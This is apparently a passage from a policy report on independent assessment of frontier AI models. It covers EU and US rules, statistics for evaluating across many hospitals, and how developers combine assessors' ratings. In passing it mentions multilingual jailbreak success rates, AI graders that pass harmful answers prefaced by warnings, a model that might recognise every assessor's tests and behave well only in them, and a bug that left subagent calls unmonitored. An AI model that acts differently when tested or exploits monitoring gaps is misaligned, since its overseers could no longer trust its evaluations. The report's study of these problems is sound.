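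Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. They can skip outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. They can also do so if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but the developer does the searching and decides who is qualified.

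California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that rely on disclosure, and neither law requires a developer to hire an outside assessor. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report that describes how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. California also considered two bills about the assessors themselves, which the table describes as they stood in 2025.

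| Rule | Must an outsider assess the model? | Who chooses and pays the outsider? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the European Commission can carry out its own evaluation | The Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations | The Act doesn't require publication of the results, but the Commission can demand them |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | A summary of the risk report where safety requires it, without sensitive details |
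| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | The framework and a report on each new model, including outsiders' involvement |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The developer, if it uses one | Much the same as in California |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Only if the developer seeks certification | The developer, from bodies approved by the state | Yearly reports by those bodies to the state |
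| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | No, but auditors doing audits that state law requires would have to register | The audited company | A register of auditors |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The companies pledge to work with one | The company | No legal duty to publish |

The Commission's power to appoint experts comes closest to what the critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted. The Commission can demand access to a model without relying on an invitation that the developer could withdraw. But this power is for cases where the Commission lacks information or suspects a serious risk, not for routine checks on every release.

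SB 813 would have given developers a reason to submit to assessment, because certification would have given them some protection in lawsuits over harm. Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned for laws that set up independent verification bodies of this kind. But developers could shop around among the approved bodies, as factories did in Gujarat, and the most lenient would get the most business. The state could withdraw its approval, but auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the regulator could strike them off for dishonesty.

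The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is easier to fulfil than the European code because nobody can enforce it. A company could also meet the pledge by choosing and paying its own assessor and giving them four days to do the work.

Disclosure laws limit one way of silencing assessors. Under SB 53, a developer in California can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR and Redwood had to negotiate something similar themselves. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside assessors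 aren't on that list, so the law offers little protection to an employee in Korbak's position who is deciding how much to tell METR.

Organisations that deploy AI systems also have duties, mostly for particular uses. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses credit, must have competent people oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. Public bodies, and companies using AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's rights before first using such a system, and notify a regulator of the results. None of these duties requires the deployer to bring in an outsider. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, and the first of these duties now apply from December 2027.

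In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools. An employer that uses one must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. In a study released in January 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers' websites and found only 18 such audits. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

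## How to organise evaluation across many deployments

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same AI system to summarise patients' notes. If one team tested the system centrally and gave it a single score, the team would miss a fault at one hospital, where old records software cuts off half of each note. If each hospital tested the system itself, that hospital would probably find the fault. But the 50 ratings might differ because of differences between the hospitals, differences between their assessors, or chance. A regulator would have to distinguish these causes to know where the system is unsafe.

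### A bad site or a harsh assessor?

Statisticians often treat a rating of this kind as a sum of four parts:

rating = overall level + site effect + assessor effect + error

The overall level is how well the system works on average. The site effect is how much better or worse it works at one hospital, and the assessor effect is how generously or harshly the assessor rates it. The error covers everything else, such as which cases the assessor happened to pick.

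If assessors at most hospitals give the system about 80 out of 100 but hospital C's own assessor gives it 60, the difference has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Overall level | Site effect at C | Effect of C's assessor | Rating at C | What C's assessor would give a typical hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad site | 80 | −20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Harsh assessor | 80 | 0 | −20 | 60 | 60 |
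| Some of each | 80 | −10 | −10 | 60 | 70 |

If every hospital has only its own assessor, nobody can tell which row is true. Checking another 1,000 cases at C wouldn't help, because more cases reduce only the error. The solution, shown in the last column, is to have C's assessor rate something that other people have rated too.

Shared test cases are the cheapest way to tell whether differences in grades come from the assessors or from the hospitals' set-ups. If every assessor grades the same set of recorded answers, differences in their grades come from the assessors. To compare set-ups, every hospital puts the same questions to its own copy of the system, and a single person grades the answers from all the hospitals. Organisers need both exercises, because if each hospital graded its own answers to the shared questions, the two effects would be mixed.

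Assessors can also rate several sites, but the accuracy of comparisons between sites depends on how the organisers arrange the visits. If each of 50 assessors rates their own hospital and the next one in a ring, a comparison between hospitals on opposite sides of the ring has to pass through 25 pairs, and the errors add up. One travelling assessor who rates all 50 hospitals adds the same number of ratings, but makes the typical error in that comparison about three and a half times smaller. Three or four travelling assessors with overlapping routes would be safer, because a single assessor might have odd views about something that matters at only a few hospitals.

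The third remedy is for a second assessor to rate a random sample of each site's cases without seeing the first assessor's grades, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. This also tests the model's assumption that an assessor is equally harsh at every site. A pharmacist who is strict about doses and relaxed about wording will look harsh at a cancer centre and generous at a skin clinic, and double rating can reveal this.

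### Where the national institutes' results differed

The best-documented attempts at testing one AI system in many settings come from a network of government AI institutes, whose members are the EU and nine countries. The network has run three joint tests, mostly to learn how to test together. In two of them, the settings were different languages.

For the pilot, institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore on a set of school maths problems. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and used different methods to pick out its final answer. Once they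 fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Without the transcripts, Singapore's lower score would have seemed to reflect the model's ability rather than the test setup.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. This time the teams had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The US team had asked it to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. Each score was correct for its own set-up, as were Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

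In the second test, Singapore's institute ran the main tests in all ten languages with the same software, while Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy and put them to two models, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). On average, native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but some gaps were large. Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in most other languages.

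Each institute graded its own languages, so a low score could reflect either a model's weakness in that language or a strict grader. For example, the models gave similar answers in French and English to a question about how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement, but only the French grader thought the answer detailed enough to act on. The Cantonese prompts were written for Hong Kong, but the graders applied Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired in Canada, so one prompt no longer tested for copyright abuse as intended. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. Most languages had few graders, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the models caused more of the variation than the graders did.

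Using one AI grader everywhere does not remove the assessor effect. The institutes' grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful details. In the third test, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), both AI graders were generally more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin. An AI grader can therefore be harsh at one site and lenient at another, so organisers have to check it against human graders at each site.

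The third test covered AI agents, which carried out tasks with software tools in nine languages. Drawing on the earlier rounds, the institutes left the AI graders' verdicts off the human graders' sheets, and institutes in Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English answers. The agents behaved safely in only about 46% and 23% of tasks on average, but the test itself caused part of this. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. Each language also had only 156 tasks, so a gap of two percentage points meant about three tasks.

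Like OpenAI's advice on harnesses, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, later guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sensibly lets assessors vary the prompts and settings to find out the most a model can do, but says they should always keep the scoring rules and graders the same.

### When no site finds a failure

Comparing sites is hardest when failures are rare. Suppose each of the 50 hospitals checks 200 randomly chosen summaries and finds no dangerous mistakes. With no failures in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so the pooled rate across all 10,000 summaries is probably below 3 in 10,000.

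This limit applies only to the average across hospitals. A hospital where the system makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of summaries has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finding none in 200 summaries. If the system makes no such mistakes at the other 49 hospitals, the average rate is 2 in 10,000, which is within the limit. All 50 hospitals could therefore report no mistakes even though one has a rate of 1%. A hospital that finds no mistakes in its own 200 summaries can conclude only that its rate is probably below about 1.5%.

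If a system fails in 1% of cases, a hospital needs to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. If the system fails in 0.1% of cases, the hospital needs to check about 3,000, which takes 250 hours, and few hospitals will give one tool that much time. These figures assume that the reviewer notices every mistake. If reviewers catch only half of them, the chance that the bad hospital finds no failures in its 200 cases rises from 13% to 37%.

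Pooling results catches failures that are spread across many sites. If five hospitals each had a 1% failure rate, the chance that none of them would find a failure is less than 1 in 20,000. Finding no failures in the pooled results is therefore good evidence against a fault in the system, but weak evidence against a fault in one hospital's set-up.

### Borrowing evidence from other sites

A few failures are not enough to rank the hospitals. If the true failure rate were 0.1% everywhere and each of the 50 hospitals tested 200 cases, about nine would find at least one failure by chance and look worse than the rest. Treating each hospital's figure as its true rate therefore exaggerates the differences between hospitals, but using the average for all of them ignores any real differences.

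Partial pooling is a compromise between these two extremes. It moves each site's figure towards the average, and moves it further if the site has few cases or if sites generally differ little:

estimate for a site = *w* × site's own rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases at the site, *σ*² is the variance of a single case and *τ*² is the variance of the true rates between sites. Suppose that the overall failure rate is 2% and that true rates typically differ from it by about one percentage point. Three hospitals each observe a failure rate of 5%, the first from 1 failure in 20 cases, the second from 10 in 200 and the third from 100 in 2,000. Their estimates are about 2.3%, 3.5% and 4.7% respectively.

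Seah and colleagues report a real use of the method, in which institutes in the UK, the EU and Australia ran two AI models on the same hacking exercises under varied settings. They then fitted a statistical model that partially pooled the two AI models' results. The choice of exercises affected the success rate most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, while making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Organisers could use a trial like this to find out which settings every site must share. It can also save money by showing how many attempts at each task are enough. In this trial, the results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly improved between five and ten.

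Partial pooling can understate the risk at an unusually unsafe site. If the small hospital in the example really does have a 5% failure rate, its estimate of 2.3% is less than half the true rate. Organisers should therefore publish the raw counts too, and investigate every serious failure whatever the estimate is. The method also works badly when nobody has found any failures, because the data then can't show how much the sites differ, and the estimates depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

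### Four ways to divide the work

Organisers can choose among four main designs, which the table compares roughly.

| Design | Cost | Privacy | Comparability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central testing | Low, with one team and one set-up | Good with invented cases, poor if sites must send records | High, but blind to local conditions | Fast, and possible before launch |
| Local testing to a common protocol | High, since every site needs skilled staff | Good, since records stay on site | Moderate, since small differences in method matter | As slow as the slowest site |
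| Federated evaluation | High to set up, lower to repeat | Good, since only scores leave the site | High if sites label their cases in the same way | Slow at first, then fast |
| Pooled incident reports | Low for each site | Mixed, since reports may identify people | Low unless sites also report how much they use the system | Fast after an accident, but too late to prevent it |

The institutes' pilot used local testing, and the teams had to spend time working out why their scores disagreed. Their second test used central testing with local grading, and found weaknesses in Japanese that an English test would have missed. The four health systems that tested Epic's updated sepsis model also followed a common protocol, so their different alert thresholds can be meaningfully compared.

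Federated evaluation sends the test to the organisations that hold the data. MedPerf, a platform from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, does this for medical AI, as Karargyris and colleagues described in 2023. A hospital registers its data without uploading them and downloads three pieces of software, which put the data into a common format, run the AI model and calculate the scores. The hospital runs all three on its own computers and approves the scores before they go to the organisers.

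In a 2022 competition, researchers used MedPerf to test 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans, at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models did well on average at new hospitals, but the worst results revealed failures on particular kinds of data. Central testing on a few hospitals' scans could easily have missed these failures.

Because the scans stay private, organisers will struggle to explain why a model failed on one. If a hospital's own experts outlined the tumour badly, a good model gets a low score, which reintroduces the assessor effect. The developer also has to let the model run on other people's computers. Developers of the most capable models rarely allow this, but a hospital could still send the test questions to the model through its normal account and return only the scores to the organisers.

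### Learning from accidents

US rules for automated vehicles are one example of how incident reports can be pooled. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and have had five days since June 2025.

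The first figures, released in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla had reported 273 of them. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. The figures also didn't include how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on. NHTSA warned people not to use the figures to compare manufacturers, though many headline writers did.

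Incident reports are much better for spotting patterns. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis after learning of 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. No single city would have had many of these. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. The reports depend on companies being honest. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, which NHTSA could demand because reporting was compulsory.

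AI systems in general have nothing comparable. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour and that monitoring concentrates on incidents that make the news. Existing databases each use their own criteria, so their combined total would mean little.

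### Testing again and again

Even a good local test goes out of date. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients, which was causing false alarms. In 2023, Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should stop treating a successful test elsewhere as proof that a tool will work for them, and should instead test it on their own patients before using it and regularly afterwards.

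Many hospitals don't run even one local test. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 61% of those using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to run these checks.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance meant to improve this. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that, under the guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it locally, name the people responsible for monitoring it, and monitor riskier tools more closely. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) adds that the guidance calls for regular bias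 audits and for voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems to independent bodies, with identifying details removed. Confidentiality may make hospitals more candid, but nobody can estimate a site effect from reports that omit the site or how often staff used the tool.

CHAI says that hospitals can interpret the guidance flexibly. This makes it easier for small hospitals to follow, but two hospitals could both comply and still produce ratings that can't be compared. Since June 2026, the Joint Commission has offered a voluntary certification based on the guidance (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the certification covers a hospital's governance and doesn't certify any AI product, so a certified hospital has a process for catching bad tools but may still be using one.

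NIST's work is useful mainly for deciding what to monitor. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds:

- whether the system still does its job
- whether the service runs reliably
- how people and the system work together
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with rules
- wider effects on people

How people and systems work together came up more in the workshop than in the published research, which suggests researchers have neglected the topic. One participant complained that teams calculate their measures differently for each use, so nobody can build a shared monitoring tool. Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and who should do it.

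### Who should do what

For the 50 hospitals, a sensible plan would combine the designs. The developer is best placed to run central tests before each release, since it can do so cheaply and still fix what it finds. It should also tell every hospital when it changes the model, the filters or the built-in instructions, so that each can decide whether to re-test.

A coordinator outside the developer, such as a regulator, an accreditor or a university, should be responsible for the common core. This would consist of a few hundred questions that every site puts to its own system, plus a smaller set of recorded answers that every assessor grades. The coordinator should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly so that the developer can't train the model on them. It should also send travelling assessors to re-rate a sample at each site, and do the partial pooling.

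Each hospital would then check a random sample of its real cases and add tests for its own abbreviations, languages, patients and software. It should report these results separately from those of the common core, because otherwise a hospital that wrote harder local tests would get a worse score. It should also report incidents together with the number of times staff used the system. NHTSA's crash data lack an equivalent figure.

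Hospitals shouldn't have to repeat everything whenever something changes. The following triggers would keep the work manageable:

| What happens | What to repeat | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, filters or instructions | Central tests, then the common core at a few varied sites, then everywhere if results shift | Developer and coordinator |
| A hospital changes its records software or how staff use the tool | The common core and local tests at that site | Hospital |
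| The mix of patients changes, or staff start rejecting far more of the advice | A fresh random sample of real cases | Hospital |
| One site reports a serious failure | A search for the same failure at every site | Coordinator |
| A year passes with none of these | The common core and a new sample | Everyone |

The yearly test is needed because the other triggers depend on somebody noticing a change. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI institute suggests that assessors with few resources save effort by first asking which results would change a decision. They would then start with light tests and move up to heavier ones, as in AISI's tiers.

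Small sites need extra help as well as a shorter checklist. A rural clinic that uses the tool 20 times a month would take 15 months to collect 300 cases, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The coordinator could group the clinic with others that have similar patients and software, and pool their results before comparing them with large hospitals. It could also lend the clinic an assessor for a few days a year. The developer could pay for this through a levy on all its customers' contracts, as long as the coordinator chooses the assessor. Until the clinic has enough cases, a clinician could check every summary before anyone relies on it, which is practical at 20 a month.

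## How to combine the assessors' findings into one rating

Even when 50 hospitals produce comparable results, someone has to weigh them alongside the developer's own tests and any outside review to reach one rating. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little consensus on how developers should act on outside results.

An outside finding informs a rating only if a different finding could have led to a different rating. A developer that would have published a "low" rating whatever the reviewers wrote has not used their review, even if it publishes the review in full. Readers can't easily check this, because only the developer's managers know how they would have responded to worse findings. The managers could help by writing down a provisional rating before the outside results arrive, along with the results that would make them raise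 it.

### Five rules for handling a disagreement

Suppose a developer's staff rate a model's risk as "low" and an outside assessor rates it as "moderate". The table shows what would happen under five rules.

| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Managers read the outsider's view and publish the rating they think is right | They can ignore the advice without telling anyone |
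| Required written answer | Managers still decide, but must publish their reasons for rejecting "moderate" | A well-written excuse satisfies the rule |
| Weighted averaging | The rating falls between the two, using weights chosen beforehand | An average can hide a serious finding |
| Most worried assessor prevails | The rating is "moderate" | One mistaken assessor can hold up a safe model |
| Separate published rating | Readers see both ratings | Nobody has to resolve the disagreement |

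Advice works well while an assessment is still in draft. In 2025, METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct its evidence, though no rule required it to. But advice is weakest when the developer least wants to hear it. Requiring the developer to answer takes a few days of its staff's time and leaves a record that people can compare with what happens later.

Brundage and colleagues favour keeping the assessors' conclusions separate. Under their proposal, auditors would choose their own criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the verdict. This preserves the outsider's opinion, but a release is a single decision, and a hospital that sees "low" from one assessor and "moderate" from another still has to decide whether to use the system. Averaging the ratings and using the most worried assessor's rating both produce a single answer, and simple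 arithmetic shows when each method is likely to go wrong.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose that *n* assessors rate the same risk on a numerical scale. Each assessor's errors have variance *v*, a measure of how widely they scatter. The errors of any two assessors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The errors in the simple average then have this variance:

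variance of the average = *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding assessors shrinks only the second term. Four insiders who work from the same documents might have *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.85. The three extra colleagues remove only 15% of the variance, and even a thousand would leave it at 0.80.

An outsider who knows the system less well might give ratings with a variance of 2, twice an insider's, but a correlation of only 0.2 with the insiders' ratings. If the insider's rating gets weight *w* and the outsider's gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined rating is *w*² + 2(1 − *w*)² + 0.57*w*(1 − *w*), where the last term comes from the correlation. This variance is lowest when the insider gets about 71% of the weight.

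| Who contributes | Weights | Variance of the combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | All on the insider | 1.00 |
| Four insiders | Equal | 0.85 |
| Five insiders | Equal | 0.84 |
| One insider and one outsider | Equal | 0.89 |
| One insider and one outsider | 71% insider, 29% outsider | 0.79 |
| Four insiders and one outsider | Equal | 0.71 |

With the best weights, the combined rating from one insider and one rather inaccurate outsider is more accurate than a rating from any number of these insiders alone. A developer that already has four internal opinions gains almost nothing from a fifth, but it gains a lot from an assessor who makes different mistakes.

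However, variance leaves out any error that the assessors share. If all the insiders rate the risk one point too low, perhaps because they trust the same faulty test, their average is also one point too low, however many of them there are. The total error is the variance plus the square of this bias, which for the four insiders is 1.85 instead of 0.85.

An unbiased outsider dilutes the insiders' bias in proportion to the outsider's weight. Weighting the insider at 71% and the outsider at 29% gives a total error of 1.29, while equal weights give 1.14. The unequal weights were best on variance alone, but they do worse on total error because they favour the insider, whose ratings are consistent but biased. If the outsider trusts the same faulty test, no choice of weights will remove the bias. This could happen if a model recognises every assessor's tests and behaves well in all of them.

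Real organisers wouldn't know any of these numbers. To estimate an assessor's bias, they need cases where the correct answer later became known, and nobody has such a record for catastrophic risks. An experiment with planted faults could supply rough figures. Until then, choosing the weights is mostly a judgement about whom to trust, and a developer that chooses them can quietly give its critics very little weight.

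Verbal ratings also have to be turned into numbers before they can be averaged, and the result depends on the scale. If "low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and "moderate" means 1 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, which treats each tenfold step as equal, gives 1 in 1,000. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, and an average of two verbal ratings is particularly likely to do so.

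### When the most worried assessor prevails

If a missed danger would be much worse than a delay, a developer might let any one assessor stop a release. Suppose four assessors work independently, and each catches 60% of real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The chance that all four miss a danger is 0.4⁴, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97%. The chance that none of them flags a safe model is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so they hold up about 19% of safe models.

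These figures depend heavily on the assessors' independence. If all four instead judged as one person in some share of cases, and independently in the rest, that share would equal the correlation between their verdicts.

| Correlation between verdicts | Real dangers caught | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 8% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% |

Four assessors with the same developer documents, training and tests may therefore provide little more protection than one. Other models of the correlation would give somewhat different figures, but counting approvals overstates the protection whenever assessors tend to miss the same dangers.

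A compromise is to stop a release only if at least two of the four assessors object. If they are independent, this catches 82% of dangerous models and delays 1.4% of safe ones. If 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, acting on a single objection would catch about 1.5 more dangerous models than waiting for two, but would delay about 15 more safe ones. Acting on a single objection is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is more than about ten times as bad as delaying a safe one. That seems easily true of a model that could help to start a pandemic, but not of one that might write poor summaries.

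Taking the highest of the assessors' numerical risk ratings tends to overstate the risk, and the overstatement grows with the number of assessors. If four independent assessors have no bias and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of their ratings will be about one point too high on average. With ten assessors, it will be about 1.5 points too high.

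A veto may also change who gets to assess, because a developer that chooses its own assessors has more reason to avoid a strict one if a single objection can stop a launch. An assessor who holds a veto may hesitate to raise a modest doubt, knowing it would block the release. A temporary hold would ease both problems, since an objection would delay the release only until someone had investigated it. According to OpenAI (2025), its board's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

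### Findings that shouldn't go into an average

Assessors often answer different questions. An outsider might estimate a 90% chance that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, while the developer's staff estimate that 5% of determined attackers would get past its filters. The average, 47.5%, is meaningless because the two figures measure different things. Multiplying them gives a 4.5% chance that a determined attacker gets such help, but only if the filters' failures are unrelated to the model's capability. If the filters fail most often on the requests where the model is most capable, the true figure is higher.

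A hospital's finding, such as a 5% error rate in summaries of patients' notes, concerns only one use of the system, so it belongs in a separate rating for that use.

Averaging also misleads when one assessor has demonstrated a failure. If three teams find no universal jailbreak and a fourth finds one, a score of 75% would be wrong, because attackers will copy the fourth team. Before that finding decides the rating, someone should check that the attack can be repeated and that it works on the product customers will use, because an apparent finding can come from a faulty set-up, as Singapore's low maths score did. If the attack passes both checks, the other teams' failure to find it should not raise the rating.

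The same problem arises when a developer combines different risks into one overall rating. Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods from other industries. One adds up the risks, giving more weight to the most relevant hazards. Another, known as "globally at least equivalent", allows a risk in one place if the organisation has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. They leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

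For catastrophic risks, the worst individual rating should probably set the overall rating. Letting a good rating on one risk offset a bad rating on another makes some sense when both risks fall on the same people and do similar kinds of harm, but treating job applicants more fairly doesn't make a model less dangerous in the hands of someone making a biological weapon. A developer that wants a one-word overall rating could use the worst one and publish the rest beside it.

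Disagreement between assessors can also help a developer decide how much safety margin to leave. Under Europe's code of practice, developers should leave a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' own thresholds often have no such margin. If two careful assessors have seen the same evidence and still rate the risk very differently, the developer has a good reason to widen the margin, whichever assessor turns out to be right.

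### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic mostly treats outside findings as advice. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it will usually seek feedback from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive any available feedback and make the final decision.

The policy requires a formal outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. The threshold is roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or that automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this threshold a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of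 reviewers.

A formal review is close to a separate published rating. The reviewers say whether they disagree with any of the report's main claims, judge the redactions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. But their review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic promises to send them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The two executives have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

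The policy's rules on outside review don't require the executives to reply to reviewers, but it recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace of AI development. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against publishing replies to reviewers' criticisms, which would hardly slow the company down.

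OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees these decisions. The framework provides for outside evaluations "when available and feasible" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

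These arrangements may be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, though the company still used the framework's Critical threshold for Astra two weeks later. thezvi quotes OpenAI describing its new embedded assessments as complementing its own safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. An assessment could complement a safety case by supporting or contradicting it, and a good rule would specify in advance what the company must do if the two conflict.

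### An accountable executive, a published reply and a route to the board

Charnock and colleagues propose a version of the required written answer for embedded assessments. The developer would name a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the assessors' findings and overseeing the response. It would then publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it is declining any others. Progress reports would follow. The assessors' own quarterly reports would list the recommendations the developer had not yet dealt with, so readers could compare the two accounts.

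Naming one person to oversee the response to assessors' findings makes it harder for a finding to stay within the team whose work it criticises. But that person may want to play down bad news or lack the authority to insist on an expensive repair. Charnock and colleagues suggest Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example, but the officer is one of the two people who approve the company's risk ratings, and so would oversee the response to criticism of their own decision. Anthropic already lets its staff take complaints about the officer's conduct to a board member, and could give outside assessors a similar route.

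Charnock and colleagues want a concern to go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee, if it is serious or the response to it is inadequate. In exceptional cases, the concern would then go to a government body, which might have the power to investigate or order repairs. They accept that developers may resist this last step while embedded assessments remain voluntary. They also leave open which findings should trigger escalation. A failure that others have reproduced and the developer hasn't fixed would be a sensible place to start, because the board wouldn't have to choose between two experts' opinions.

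Assessors can't escalate a problem if they don't know that it persists, which is another reason for them to stay involved continuously. Brundage and colleagues would routinely send full audit reports to boards and executives. This would make escalation less important, because directors would see criticism even if nobody thought it serious enough to escalate.

METR's three-week stay at Anthropic shows that an informal arrangement can work well when the developer agrees with the finding. METR found a bug that left an AI agent's calls to subagents unmonitored. Subagents are helpers to which the agent hands parts of its work. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR's public report describes no formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

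That finding changed a safeguard but not a rating or a release. METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of its written reviews, so those reviews don't show how the company would respond if an outsider rejected one. The closest test so far is METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had adopted the GovAI-led proposal, it would have to reply to any recommendation that followed from that view and publish its reasons if it declined to follow the recommendation.
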